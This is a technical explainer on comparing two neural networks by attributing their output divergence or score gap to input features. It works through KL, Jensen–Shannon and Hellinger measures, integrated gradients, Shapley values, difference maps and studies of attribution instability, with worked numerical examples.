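# Attributing the Disagreement Between Two Neural Networks to Input Features

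## What it means for two networks to disagree on an input

A neural network is a function with parameters that training adjusts to fit a set of examples. Its input consists of features, such as the pixels of an image, the tokens (words or pieces of words) of a text, or the columns of a table. Two networks can disagree on an input by producing different outputs, or by producing the same output through different calculations. For example, one might rely on an animal's ears and the other on the grass behind it. Attributing the disagreement means measuring how far apart the two networks are on that input and dividing that measurement among the features.

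Researchers also use "disagreement" to mean that two explanation methods give conflicting accounts of a single network. In a comparison of two networks, this kind of disagreement matters mainly as a source of error.

### Measuring the gap between two outputs

A classifier usually ends in a step called softmax, which turns one raw score per class into probabilities that add up to 1. These probabilities are the network's output distribution on the input. A language model's output distribution is over the tokens that could come next. Suppose network A gives a photograph a probability of 0.9 for "cat" and 0.1 for "dog", while network B gives 0.6 and 0.4. Both networks label the photograph a cat, so comparing only their labels would miss the difference between their distributions.

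An output divergence is a number that measures how far apart two output distributions are on one input. Write P for A's distribution and Q for B's, with pₖ and qₖ for the probabilities they give to class k. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is

KL(P‖Q) = Σₖ pₖ ln(pₖ / qₖ).

For the photograph it equals 0.226. With the networks swapped it equals 0.311, so the order matters. It is infinite if B gives zero probability to a class that A gives positive probability.

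The Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence removes both difficulties by comparing each distribution with their average, M = (P + Q)/2:

JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M).

The Jensen-Shannon divergence is symmetric and never exceeds ln 2, about 0.693. For the photograph, it is 0.063. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023), a survey of ways to compare networks, describes it as a common choice for measuring disagreement.

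The squared Hellinger distance is based on the overlap of the two distributions, called the Bhattacharyya coefficient. To compute this coefficient, we multiply the two probabilities of each class, take the square root of each product, and add up the results.

H²(P, Q) = 1 − Σₖ √(pₖqₖ) = ½ Σₖ (√pₖ − √qₖ)²

The squared distance runs from 0, for identical distributions, to 1, for distributions with no class in common. For the photograph, the overlap is 0.935 and the squared distance is 0.065. The second form of the formula is a sum of squares, so no class can contribute a negative amount; "cat" contributes 0.015 and "dog" 0.050. The terms of KL(P‖Q) can be negative, and here they are +0.365 for "cat" and −0.139 for "dog". Both formulas divide the disagreement among output classes, so attributing it to input features takes further work.

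The simplest measure over a whole test set is the disagreement rate, the fraction of inputs on which the two networks' top classes differ. It is easy to interpret but coarse. Klabunde and colleagues point out that a tiny change in probability can flip the label of an input near the boundary between two classes, while a large change elsewhere may leave the label the same. Accuracy also limits the rate, which cannot exceed the sum of the two networks' error rates.

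Networks with nearly equal accuracy can still differ on many individual inputs. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, trained pools of 100 networks on each of five datasets, varying only the random elements of training: the starting weights, the order of the data, and dropout (randomly switching off neurons). They kept the networks whose accuracy was within a small tolerance of the best in the pool. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, average accuracy was about 86%, with a standard deviation of half a percentage point or less. Yet for up to roughly half of the test images, at least two of the retained networks predicted different classes. This share can be larger than the disagreement between any two networks because the retained group can hold dozens. Two networks that are each right on 86%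 of images can differ on at most 28% of them. On Fashion-MNIST, an easier set of clothing images, the share on which any retained networks disagreed was typically below 20%.

### Attributing one network's output to its features

Feature attribution explains a single number computed by a network, such as the raw score or the probability of one class. It gives each input feature a score for how much it contributed to that number. The list of scores is an attribution map, and for images people usually draw it as a heatmap. We write f(x) for the number and x₁, …, xₙ for the features.

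The simplest score is the gradient,

gᵢ = ∂f(x)/∂xᵢ,

the rate at which the output changes when feature i changes slightly. It describes the immediate neighbourhood of the input and can miss a feature's whole effect. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. As x goes from 0 to 2, the output rises from 0 to 1. But the function is flat beyond x = 1, so the gradient at x = 2 is zero, and the only feature there is gets no credit for the change.

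Their remedy, integrated gradients, needs a baseline: a reference input x′ that stands for "feature absent", such as a black image. The method follows the straight line from the baseline to the input, averages the gradient along the way, and multiplies by the distance the feature has moved:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα.

In the example with baseline 0, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second. The average gradient is ½ and the distance is 2, so the score is 1, which is the full change in the output. In practice, approximating the integral takes 20 to 300 gradient calculations.

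Shapley values come from the theory of cooperative games, where they divide a group's earnings among its members. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, made them a standard tool for explaining models under the name SHAP. Let N be the set of all n features, and let v(S) be the network's output when the features in a subset S keep their actual values and all the others take their baseline values. Then

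φᵢ = Σ_{S ⊆ N∖{i}} [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ].

The second bracket is the change in output when feature i switches from its baseline value to its actual value. The first bracket weights that change so that φᵢ is its average over every order in which the features could switch. Computing the full sum takes 2ⁿ evaluations of the network. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, put the practical limit at about 20 features, beyond which one has to estimate the sum by sampling.

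An attribution is exact, or complete, when its scores sum to the quantity it explains. For integrated gradients and for Shapley values with a fixed baseline, that quantity is f(x) − f(x′). The plain gradient is not exact. Exactness is a useful check on the total, but it does not determine how the total is divided among the features. For f = min(x₁, x₂) at the input (1, 3) with baseline (0, 0), integrated gradients give the whole output of 1 to x₁, because x₁ is the smaller value all along the straight line from the baseline to the input. Shapley values give each feature ½. Both attributions are exact, and Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one over the other is somewhat subjective.

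The baseline matters just as much. Sarpong and Commey use f = x₁x₂ at the input (1, 1). Integrated gradients give (½, ½) with the baseline (0, 0), but (0, 1) with the baseline (1, 0), because only the second feature then differs from the input. The network and its prediction are the same in both cases, and each attribution is correct for its baseline.

Attribution scores are also signed, so a feature that lowers the output relative to the baseline gets a negative score. With f = 5x₁ − 2x₂, input (1, 1) and baseline (0, 0), the scores are 5 and −2, which sum to the output of 3. For linear functions like this one, integrated gradients and Shapley values both give each feature a score equal to its weight times its difference from the baseline.

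### Agreement for different reasons

A network that returns x₁ and a network that returns x₂ both output 1 at the input (1, 1). Every measure of output divergence between them is zero there, although they use no feature in common. Real networks can resemble this pair. According to Klabunde and colleagues, if two networks' outputs differ, their activations must differ at some layer, unless the difference comes from the final classification layer, but similar outputs do not guarantee similar activations.

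Apicella and colleagues took pairs of networks from their pools that predicted the same class for the same input, computed an attribution map for each network, and counted how many of the highest-scoring features the two maps shared. On the tabular datasets, networks with different starting weights generally shared fewer top features than networks that differed only in data order or dropout. The pattern held for all four attribution methods they tried, though it was weaker on images. They call this attribution-based evidence, because a difference between two maps doesn't prove that the networks' internal mechanisms differ.

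Some evidence suggests that outputs and internal representations are only loosely related within single networks too. *Decoupling Semantic Similarity from Spatial Alignment for Neural Networks* (2024) compared pairs of images inside ImageNet classifiers and found that similarity in the last hidden layer correlated only weakly with the JS divergence between the output distributions for the two images. A poor measure of internal similarity could produce the same weak correlation, so the result is only suggestive.

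Attribution methods vary in how much of a difference in calculation their maps can show. Integrated gradients satisfy what Sundararajan and colleagues call implementation invariance, which means that two networks that compute the same function on all inputs get identical maps, whatever their internal wiring. The method can therefore distinguish the x₁ network from the x₂ network, which are different functions that give the same output at one point, but it cannot distinguish two networks that agree on every input and calculate differently. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a family of rules that pass an output score back to the inputs layer by layer, does depend on the wiring. Sundararajan and colleagues count this as a defect, which is fair when the goal is to explain a function, but the same dependence can reveal how two calculations differ.

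### Explanation methods that conflict on one model

Attribution maps are unstable across methods, and anyone who uses them to compare two networks has to account for this. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, and 21 of them had often encountered conflicting explanations of the same prediction. The conflicts that mattered to them were different top features, a different order among those features, or opposite signs.

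The team then ran six explanation methods on four datasets. On ImageNet photographs, the pixel rankings from integrated gradients and from SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, were effectively unrelated, with a correlation of 0.001. On the same data, LIME, which fits a simple linear model around the input, and KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values, had a correlation of 0.90. But LIME and KernelSHAP scored whole patches of the image instead of single pixels, which may explain some of the difference. In a follow-up study, 14 practitioners said they encountered such conflicts between methods in their daily work. Half of them used personal rules of thumb to resolve the conflicts, and another 36% described no explicit way of resolving them.

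Sarpong and Commey trace many of these conflicts to choices built into each method, such as the baseline or the meaning of "absent". On that view, looking for one correct map is usually a mistake. A comparison of two networks can still be sound if it uses the same method, baseline and explained quantity for both; otherwise, part of the apparent disagreement comes from the explanation rather than the networks.

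### Dividing a disagreement among the features

Let D be a non-negative number that measures how far apart two networks are on one input. The problem is to find shares m₁, …, mₙ, one per feature, such that

m₁ + … + mₙ = D, with every mᵢ ≥ 0.

Non-negative shares can be read as percentages of the measured disagreement D. If a pixel region holds 40% of D, no negative share elsewhere offsets it. Signed scores can cancel each other. For example, scores of +100 and −99 sum to 1, a total that does not indicate how large they are. However, unlike a signed score, a non-negative share does not show which of the two networks relies more on the feature.

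Giving every feature an equal share, D/n, satisfies both conditions but doesn't explain why the networks disagree. A useful division also needs a reason for each feature's share, based on the networks themselves. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) provides such a reason when D is the squared Hellinger distance between the two networks' distributions over backward routes from the output towards the input. The resulting shares form a disagreement map. This D compares the networks' calculations, so it can be large even when their output distributions are identical.

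In practice, the need to explain a disagreement arises mostly when a model changes. Suppose a bank retrains its credit model on a new year of data. Overall accuracy stays the same, but the new model refuses an applicant whom the old one would have accepted. The bank would want to know which features of the application account for the change. Apicella and colleagues give such inconsistent decisions about the same person over time as a reason to care about differences between models. The same question arises with fine-tuning, which trains an existing network further on new data, and with distillation, in which a small network learns to imitate a large one and may match its answers while relying on other features. Even without an update, a developer often has to choose among several equally accurate models. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025), a review of research on that situation, treats this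 choice as one with real-world consequences, since such models often give conflicting predictions or feature scores.

A pair of linear functions is small enough to work through by hand and already shows where the methods part ways. Let

f_A(x) = 3x₁ + x₂ and f_B(x) = x₁ + 2x₂,

with input (1, 1) and baseline (0, 0). At the input, A's score is 4 and B's is 3. At the baseline both scores are 0. The difference function is d(x) = f_A(x) − f_B(x) = 2x₁ − x₂, and it equals 1 at the input.

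## Subtracting one model's attribution map from the other's

The simplest way to attribute a disagreement is to compute an attribution map for each model with the same method and subtract one map from the other. For the linear pair, integrated gradients and Shapley values both give A the map (3, 1) and B the map (1, 2), so the difference map is (2, −1). A positive score means the feature raises A's output more than B's, and a negative score means the reverse. The scores sum to 1, the gap between the two outputs.

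The absolute values sum to 3, three times the gap. As percentages of the gap, the two features' differences are 200% and −100%, which are awkward to read as shares. Dividing the absolute values by 3 gives ⅔ and ⅓, but these are shares of the total absolute difference in attribution, not of the gap.

The signs of the difference map are still informative. At the input (1, 2), both models output 5, so there is no gap to divide between the features. The difference map is (2, −2), which correctly shows that A gets more of its output from the first feature than B does, and less from the second.

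### Linearity in the model

Write φᵢ(f) for the score that a method gives feature i when it explains the function f. The method is linear in the model if

φᵢ(a·f + b·g) = a·φᵢ(f) + b·φᵢ(g)

for any two functions f and g and any numbers a and b. Setting a = 1 and b = −1 gives

φᵢ(f_A) − φᵢ(f_B) = φᵢ(f_A − f_B).

The difference map is then the attribution map of the difference function d = f_A − f_B, as if d were a single model.

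The gradient is linear because the derivative of a difference is the difference of the derivatives. Integrated gradients are also linear because they average gradients along a line and multiply by a distance that is the same for both models. Shapley values are linear because the Shapley formula is a weighted sum of the values given to subsets of features, and the value that d gives to any subset S is v_A(S) − v_B(S). Sarpong and Commey list linearity among the four axioms that uniquely determine the Shapley value.

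If the method is also exact, the difference map sums to

d(x) − d(x′) = [f_A(x) − f_B(x)] − [f_A(x′) − f_B(x′)].

With an exact method, the difference map sums to the gap at the input minus the gap at the baseline. In the linear pair, the gap at the baseline is zero. If we add 5 to every output of A, the gap at the input becomes 6, but the difference map is still (2, −1), which sums to 1. No feature receives the other 5, because it is already present at the baseline. Plain gradients are linear but not exact, so the difference of two gradients need not sum to the change in the gap.

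Rescaling the maps before subtracting them breaks linearity. Suppose we put the two maps on a common scale by dividing each by its own sum. A's map becomes (0.75, 0.25) and B's becomes (0.33, 0.67), so their difference is (0.42, −0.42). This difference sums to zero, as it would for any two models whose maps we rescaled this way, so the sum no longer shows the size of the gap between the models.

LRP breaks the argument in another way, because its rules normalise inside each network. Sundararajan and colleagues give two small networks that compute the same function with different wiring:

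f = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂)) and g = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂)).

At the input (3, 1), f and g both output 1. The basic LRP rule splits a neuron's score among its inputs in proportion to what each contributes. In f, the last neuron receives 3 from x₁ and −1 from x₂, which total 2, so the scores are 3/2 and −1/2. g subtracts the constant 1 earlier, so its last neuron receives 2 and −1, which total 1, and the scores are 2 and −1. Subtracting g's map from f's gives (−1/2, 1/2), although f − g is zero everywhere. Integrated gradients with baseline (0, 0) gives (3/2, −1/2) for both networks, so the difference map is zero.

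Each LRP map here sums to its network's output, so the difference map sums to the difference between the outputs. But it generally can't be read as an attribution of the difference function, because the denominators come from each network's own activations. The exception is ReLU networks without constant terms, for which Sarpong and Commey note that one common LRP rule reduces to the gradient multiplied by the input, which is linear in the model.

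### Delta-Audit

Hemmat and Fatemi (2025), in *Delta-Audit*, turned subtraction into a routine check on model updates. They call the old version A and the new one B and subtract in the order B minus A, so their signs are the reverse of those above. Their attribution method is occlusion, which replaces one feature with its baseline value and records how far the score falls:

φⱼ(x) = f(x) − f(x with feature j at its baseline).

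The baseline is the feature's average in the training data (the mean, combined with the median where both are available). The score f is the model's margin for one reference class, or the log-odds of that class if the model provides only probabilities. For each input, both versions use the class B predicts as the reference class. When Hemmat and Fatemi used A's predicted class instead, the maps matched the change in output less well.

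They summarise the difference maps with several measures, averaged over test inputs:

- Magnitude is the sum of the absolute scores in the difference map.
- Concentration is the fraction of that magnitude held by the ten largest scores.
- Rank agreement compares the ten highest-scoring features of A with those of B. It is the number of features in both lists divided by the number in either.
- Redistribution is the JS divergence between the two maps, after taking absolute values and scaling each map to sum to 1.
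- Conservation error is the average absolute gap between the sum of the difference map and the change in the score.
- Coupling is the correlation, across inputs, between the magnitude and the absolute change in the score.

The experiments covered 45 settings, combining three datasets, five model families and three A/B pairs per family. The datasets were Breast Cancer (569 samples, 30 features), Wine (178 samples, 13 features) and Digits (1,797 images of 64 pixels each). None of the models was a neural network. The two models in each pair differed in one hyperparameter, such as the depth of the trees in a random forest or the number of neighbours in a nearest-neighbour classifier. The averages for each family follow.

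| Model family | Magnitude | Conservation error | Coupling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 36.23 | 29.61 | 0.81 |
| Nearest neighbours | 19.36 | 17.97 | 0.42 |
| Gradient boosting | 9.30 | 5.00 | 0.17 |
| Logistic regression | 4.24 | 0.53 | 0.39 |
| Support vector machine | 2.19 | 0.94 | 0.44 |

The conservation errors are the most important numbers here. For random forests and nearest neighbours, the error is more than 80% of the magnitude, so the difference map does not come close to dividing up the change in score. Occlusion is linear in the model but not exact. With f = x₁x₂ at (1, 1) and baseline (0, 0), removing either feature removes the whole output, so each scores 1 and the map sums to 2, although the output changes by only 1. Hemmat and Fatemi recommend checking with integrated gradients when the error is high. But even an exact method could leave an error on their measure,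 because they compare the map with the gap between the models' scores at the input and do not subtract the gap at the baseline.

Comparing magnitudes across model families is risky. Random forests and nearest-neighbour classifiers have the highest magnitudes, but they are also the two families for which the standard software provides only probabilities. Hemmat and Fatemi therefore scored them by log-odds, which become very large in magnitude when a probability is close to 0 or 1.

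Within model families, limiting a random forest's trees to depth 5 on Breast Cancer produced the largest shift, with a magnitude of 78.55 and a coupling of 0.94. Raising the number of neighbours from 5 to 10 on Digits gave a magnitude of 65.81 but a coupling of only 0.28. Changing a support vector machine's kernel on Breast Cancer gave the highest coupling, 0.998. Gradient boosting is a counterexample to Hemmat and Fatemi's conclusion that structural changes produce large difference maps that track behaviour. Increasing its tree depth from 3 to 5 gave couplings of 0.35, 0.37 and 0.04 on the three datasets, and on Breast Cancer it produced the study's largest redistribution, 0.357.

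High coupling is also weaker evidence than it looks, because some of the correlation may come from how the scores are calculated. Under occlusion, each feature's score in the difference map is the change in output at x minus the change in output with that feature removed, so the change at x enters every score. Coupling also concerns only the size of the map, so it cannot confirm that the map picks out the right features.

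At the other extreme, five pairs had perfect rank agreement and zero conservation error. The two versions in each pair were probably the same model, though Hemmat and Fatemi describe the changes as cosmetic updates. Three of the pairs changed only the algorithm that searches for nearest neighbours. A fourth changed how many features a random forest considers at each split of the Wine data, from √13 to log₂13, and both round down to 3. The fifth switched between two formulas for a kernel width that give the same value on standardised data. The zeros show that the code works, but not how the measures respond to a small but real change. The concentration measure is uninformative on Wine because ten of the dataset's 13 features will usually hold nearly all of the magnitude.

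Hemmat and Fatemi also propose thresholds for classifying an update as benign or risky. An update is benign if coupling is below 0.2, rank agreement is above 0.9, conservation error is near zero and magnitude is in the lowest quarter. It is risky if coupling is below 0.2 and magnitude is medium or large, or if redistribution exceeds 0.15. They offer these as defaults for small tables of data and leave calibration against human judgement to future work. Until the thresholds are calibrated, they are best used to decide which updates to look at first.

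### Why both models need the same settings

Sarpong and Commey's point about conflicting methods applies equally when one method is used on two models. If the two calculations differ in anything besides the models, that difference also appears in the difference map.

Two attribution maps of the same model can differ if they use different baselines. Changing the baseline moved the integrated gradients of x₁x₂ from (½, ½) to (0, 1), so subtracting the second map from the first gives (½, −½) even though the model is the same. Baselines can end up different by accident. If a bank retrains its credit model on a new year of applicants and uses each year's average applicant as the baseline, the difference map will mix the change in the model with the change in the applicants.

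The target, which is the number that the maps explain, also has to be the same for both models. If A predicts "cat", B predicts "dog", and each map explains its own model's prediction, then subtracting the maps doesn't attribute a gap between the models on any one class. Using the raw score for "cat" in both networks is better, but adding the same amount to every class score leaves the softmax output unchanged. Two networks can therefore give identical probabilities on every input and still have different raw scores for "cat", so their difference map could be large. Log-odds, or the difference between two class scores, avoid this problem.

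Finally, the features must match. Two language models may split the same word into different tokens, so their scores can't be subtracted token by token. One remedy is to add up the scores within each word, which preserves the total if the method is exact. With Shapley values, though, the sum can differ from the score the word would get as a single feature, so both models need the same treatment.

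### Identical labels with unrelated gradients

Even when the settings match, a large difference map may not mean that the models make different decisions or that one of them has learned something new. For gradient maps, Black, Leino and Fredrikson (2021) proved a theorem in *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions* that rules out inferring different decisions from a large difference.

Let H be any classifier with two labels, +1 and −1, and let g be any unrelated function that is bounded, continuous and piecewise differentiable. By the theorem, there is another classifier that assigns the same label as H to every input, and whose score has the same gradient as g everywhere except in an arbitrarily thin band around H's decision boundary.

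The proof constructs the new score by adding a constant to g that makes it positive wherever H assigns +1, and subtracting a constant that makes it negative wherever H assigns −1. The sign of the new score then matches H, and the constants do not affect the gradient. The score would jump at the boundary, so inside the thin band the construction scales it smoothly down to zero.

For example, let H label an input by the sign of x₁ alone, and let g = sin x₂. Away from the boundary, the new score is sin x₂ plus a constant on one side and minus a constant on the other, so its gradient is (0, cos x₂). A gradient map therefore attributes the score entirely to x₂, even though x₁ alone determines the label.

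The gradient in this example still describes the score correctly, because the score varies with x₂ and is locally flat in x₁. The theorem is consistent with the fact that two models with the same scores everywhere must have the same gradients wherever those gradients exist. It also concerns gradients at a point, whereas integrated gradients from (−1, 0) to (1, 0) follow a path across the boundary and give all the credit to x₁. For a difference map, the theorem implies that agreement on labels places almost no limit on how different the two gradient maps can be.

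The theorem proves that such classifiers exist, but training might never produce them. Black and colleagues therefore measured how much gradient maps vary among networks that someone might train. On each of five tabular datasets, they trained 500 networks that differed only in their random seed and another 500 that were each trained with one example left out. They compared the gradient maps of 24 networks in pairs, on the same test inputs. For reference, they also compared a single network's maps for different inputs.

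On German Credit, a set of loan applicants, two networks with different seeds shared on average 27% of their top five features, or just over one feature. The rank correlation between their maps was 0.25. On Seizure, a set of brain recordings that the networks classified with about 97% accuracy, the correlation was 0.32. A single network's maps for two different recordings had a correlation of 0.29, almost as high. The correlation between networks was higher on other datasets, at 0.83 on Adult (census records) and 0.75 on Taiwanese Credit. Leaving out one training example changed the maps less than changing the seed did, but on German Credit it still lowered the correlation to 0.59.

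Given these figures, one control for any difference map between an old model and a new one is to retrain the old model with several seeds and compute the difference maps among the copies. If those maps are as large as the map between old and new, the update may not have changed anything that matters. Averaging also helps, since Black and colleagues found that gradient maps averaged over larger groups of networks agreed better from group to group. For a linear attribution method, the averaged map is the attribution map of the group's average score, so subtracting two averaged maps attributes the difference between the two groups' average scores.

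### Accurate models from different classes

Changing the type of model may shift attributions more than retraining does. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) compared five kinds of model on 24 tabular datasets. Four were tree-based (XGBoost, LightGBM, CatBoost and random forests) and one was linear (logistic regression). Average accuracy ranged from 79.2% for logistic regression to 82.7% for XGBoost. The study used only the test inputs on which all five models predicted the same label, about 68% of the total. For each input and each pair of models, Thackshanaramana computed the rank correlation between the two Shapley maps, for a total of 93,510 comparisons.

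In 35.4% of them the correlation was below 0.5. The correlation averaged 0.676 for pairs of tree models and 0.415 for pairs of a tree model and logistic regression. The proposed explanation is that a linear model's Shapley score for a feature depends only on that feature's own value, whereas in a tree model the effect of one feature can depend on another. On 200 census records that XGBoost and logistic regression classified identically, the leading features were marital status, relationship and occupation for XGBoost, and education, sex and age for logistic regression. An auditor checking for reliance on sex could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the two models.

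Two models are "equivalent" here if they predict the same labels. Their scores could still differ, and if they do, correct Shapley maps should differ too, because the maps explain scores. The study also departs from the rule of shared settings by using TreeSHAP, an exact algorithm for trees, on the tree models and KernelSHAP, which samples, on logistic regression. The two algorithms can define an absent feature differently when features are correlated, so this difference may account for part of the gap between trees and linear models. When Thackshanaramana repeated the test on five datasets with LIME for both kinds of model, the gap fell from 0.261 to 0.078. Thackshanaramana plausibly attributes the fall to LIME's use of a linear approximation for every model, but removing the mismatch between the SHAP algorithms could also have contributed.

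A second experiment was meant to separate the effect of model class from the effect of randomness in training. On identical data splits, the attributions of two XGBoost models with different seeds had a correlation of 1.000, while those of XGBoost and logistic regression had a correlation of 0.369. Thackshanaramana regards this as the central result. But with its default settings, which the study's main experiment used, XGBoost samples neither rows nor columns, so changing the seed should produce the same model. If this experiment also used the defaults, the perfect correlation is not evidence that attributions stay the same after retraining.

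The results for neural networks support the opposite conclusion. Pairs of neural networks in a further comparison had an average correlation of 0.552, and 34.4% of comparisons fell below 0.5. Neural networks paired with tree models or with linear models averaged 0.509, so neural networks agreed only slightly more with each other than with other kinds of model. Thackshanaramana attributes this to training runs that settle on different solutions and acknowledges that it does not fit neatly with an explanation based on model class. The random seed may affect a difference map between two neural networks nearly as much as the choice of model does.

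## Attributing the divergence between the outputs

A difference map explains the gap between two models on a single score. An output divergence covers their whole output distributions, and it too is a function of the input x, for instance

D(x) = KL(P(x)‖Q(x)).

Any method that explains one network's output can also explain D, because the two networks and the comparison together form one larger function. When each network returns a single score, the simplest D is the squared difference between the scores, D(x) = d(x)². For the linear pair, D(x) = (2x₁ − x₂)², which equals 1 at the input (1, 1) and 0 at the baseline (0, 0). Subtracting the two networks' attribution maps does not attribute D, because D is not a linear combination of their outputs.

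### Why the plain gradient fails

D is never negative, and it is zero wherever the two distributions match. An input on which the models agree is therefore a minimum of D, and a smooth function has zero gradient at a minimum. For the squared gap, the chain rule gives

∇D = 2d · ∇d,

which is zero whenever d is zero, whatever the value of ∇d. At the input (1, 2), where both linear models output 5, the gradient of D is (0, 0), although the difference map there is (2, −2). Replacing d² with |d| doesn't help, because |d| has a kink at zero and no gradient there.

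The same problem arises in research on the internal workings of networks. Attribution patching uses a gradient to estimate the effect of changing an internal activation, which avoids running the network again for every change. If the effect is measured as the KL divergence between the original output distribution and the changed one, every gradient is zero at the starting point, because the two distributions are identical there. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) pointed this out and used other measures. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) kept the KL divergence but measured effects directly, without using gradients, by switching off 100 internal features one at a time.

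A Taylor expansion shows where the missing information is. For a small step δ away from x,

D(x + δ) ≈ D(x) + ∇D · δ + ½ δᵀHδ,

where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. If the models agree at x, the first two terms are zero and the quadratic term is the leading one. For the linear pair H is [[8, −4], [−4, 2]] everywhere, and the step from the baseline to (1, 1) gives ½(8 − 4 − 4 + 2) = 1, which is all of D. Curvature matters for other measures too. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) traces most of the error of attribution patching to a quadratic term of this kind. That work concerns internal activations, but the expansion is the same for input features.

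### Integrated gradients and Shapley values

Integrated gradients avoid the problem by averaging the gradient along the line from the baseline to the input. On the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the point at fraction α has d = α, so the gradient of D is 2α · (2, −1). Its average is (2, −1), and each feature changes by 1, so the scores are (2, −1), which sum to D = 1.

For Shapley values we need D for every subset of features, with the others at their baseline values.

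| Features at their actual values | d | D = d² |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| x₁ only | 2 | 4 |
| x₂ only | −1 | 1 |
| both | 1 | 1 |

Averaging over the two orders in which the features can switch gives

φ₁ = ½[(4 − 0) + (1 − 1)] = 2,
φ₂ = ½[(1 − 0) + (1 − 4)] = −1.

These shares are the same as before. They also match the difference map, but only because d is 1 here. When two linear models agree at the baseline, both methods give each feature its difference-map score multiplied by d(x). At (2, 2) the difference map is (4, −2) and d is 2, so the shares are (8, −4) and sum to D = 4. At (1, 2) d is 0, so both shares are 0. Integrated gradients and Shapley values therefore don't show that the two models agree there for different reasons. There is no output divergence to attribute at that point, so this isn't a fault in the methods.

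In both methods, the shares sum to D(x) − D(x′), so they leave out the value of D at the baseline. If we add 5 to every output of A, D is 25 at the baseline and 36 at the input. The shares become (22, −11), which sum to 11, and no feature receives the other 25. The same constant left the difference map at (2, −1). Squaring makes the offset interact with the features, so a disagreement that doesn't depend on the input can inflate every share. If the models disagree more at the baseline than at the input, the shares sum to a negative number.

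It therefore helps to choose a baseline on which the two models agree. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend one where the network's score is near zero, and report that a black image usually works for image models. If the models are compared on that score and both scores are near zero, the gap between them is too. This advice isn't enough for comparing output distributions, because each network's class probabilities add up to 1 even on a black image, and the two networks may spread them differently. Sarpong and Commey list other common baselines, including the average input, a blurred copy of the image and a paraphrase of the sentence. Evaluating D at each candidate takes little compute and shows how much disagreement the attribution would leave out.

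Computing Shapley values also requires evaluating D on mixtures of the input and the baseline, and Sundararajan and colleagues suspect that mixtures unlike anything in the training data produce artefacts. I expect this problem to be worse for a divergence than for a single output, because training tends to make two networks agree on realistic inputs but not on half-blanked ones.

### What a negative share means

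The share of x₂ is negative because x₂ lowers D on average across the two orders in which the features can be set to their actual values. If x₁ is set first, D is 4, and setting x₂ lowers it to 1. If x₂ is set first, it raises D from 0 to 1. The share of x₂ is the average of these changes, −3 and +1, which is −1. A feature can have a negative share even when the models treat it differently. Here they give x₂ different weights, and that difference partly offsets their difference on x₁.

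Shapley shares cannot be negative if adding a feature never lowers D, a property called monotonicity. *LandscapeSHAP* (2026), which applies Shapley values to summaries of the shape of data, gives a short proof. In a monotone game every change v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) is at least zero, and a Shapley value is a weighted average of such changes. Monotonicity is sufficient but not necessary. If D is 0 with neither of two features, 2 with either one alone and 1 with both, the second feature added always lowers D, yet both shares are ½. For two linear models that agree at the baseline, the squared gap is monotone only if all the nonzero scores in the difference map have the same sign, and nothing in the training of two networks makes that likely.

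Changing the weights on the orders can remove the negative share. *Generalized Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (2026) recounts Weber's theorem that an attribution averages over orders with some set of probabilities if and only if it is exact and linear, gives nothing to a feature that never changes the value, and gives no negative shares in monotone games. If x₁ comes first with probability p, the shares here are (4p, 1 − 4p). Both are non-negative for any p up to ¼, but they range from (0, 1) at p = 0 to (1, 0) at p = ¼, so we could attribute the entire disagreement to either feature.

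Rescaling has the same weakness. Scaling the absolute values to sum to D gives (⅔, ⅓), as it did for the difference map. Squaring the scores first gives (0.8, 0.2), and discarding the negative score gives (1, 0). All three results are exact and non-negative, and the choice between them depends on the person doing the rescaling rather than on the networks.

Some methods nevertheless aim for both properties. *Gradient-based Uncertainty Attribution for Explainable Bayesian Deep Learning* (2023) aims to divide a network's uncertainty completely among the pixels, using only positive scores and avoiding vanishing gradients. It justifies positive scores on the grounds that uncertainty comes from imperfections in the data. This reasoning doesn't easily apply to disagreement between two models, because a perfectly clear feature can reduce the disagreement that another feature causes.

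### Two models as an ensemble of two

Most work on attributing disagreement goes under the name of uncertainty. An ensemble is a group of networks trained for the same task, and the spread of their predictions serves as an estimate of how unsure they are. Two models form an ensemble of two. Each score lies a distance of d/2 from their mean, so the variance is

s² = ½[(d/2)² + (d/2)²] = d²/4.

For the linear pair, the scores are 4 and 3, so their mean is 3.5 and their variance is 0.25. Multiplying any attribution of the variance by 4 gives an attribution of the squared gap.

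The JS divergence between output distributions is also linked to an ensemble's uncertainty. The entropy of a distribution, H(P) = −Σₖ pₖ ln pₖ, is zero when one class has all the probability and largest when every class is equally likely. Researchers measure an ensemble's total uncertainty by the entropy of its average distribution and split it into two parts. The aleatoric part is the average of the members' own entropies and represents noise in the data. The rest is the epistemic part, which is positive only if the members disagree. *DISCO* (2025) shows that the epistemic part equals the JS divergence for equally weighted models. For the photograph with probabilities (0.9, 0.1) and (0.6, 0.4), the average distribution has entropy 0.562 and the two networks have entropies 0.325 and 0.673. Subtracting their mean, 0.499, from 0.562 leaves 0.063, the JS divergence computed earlier.

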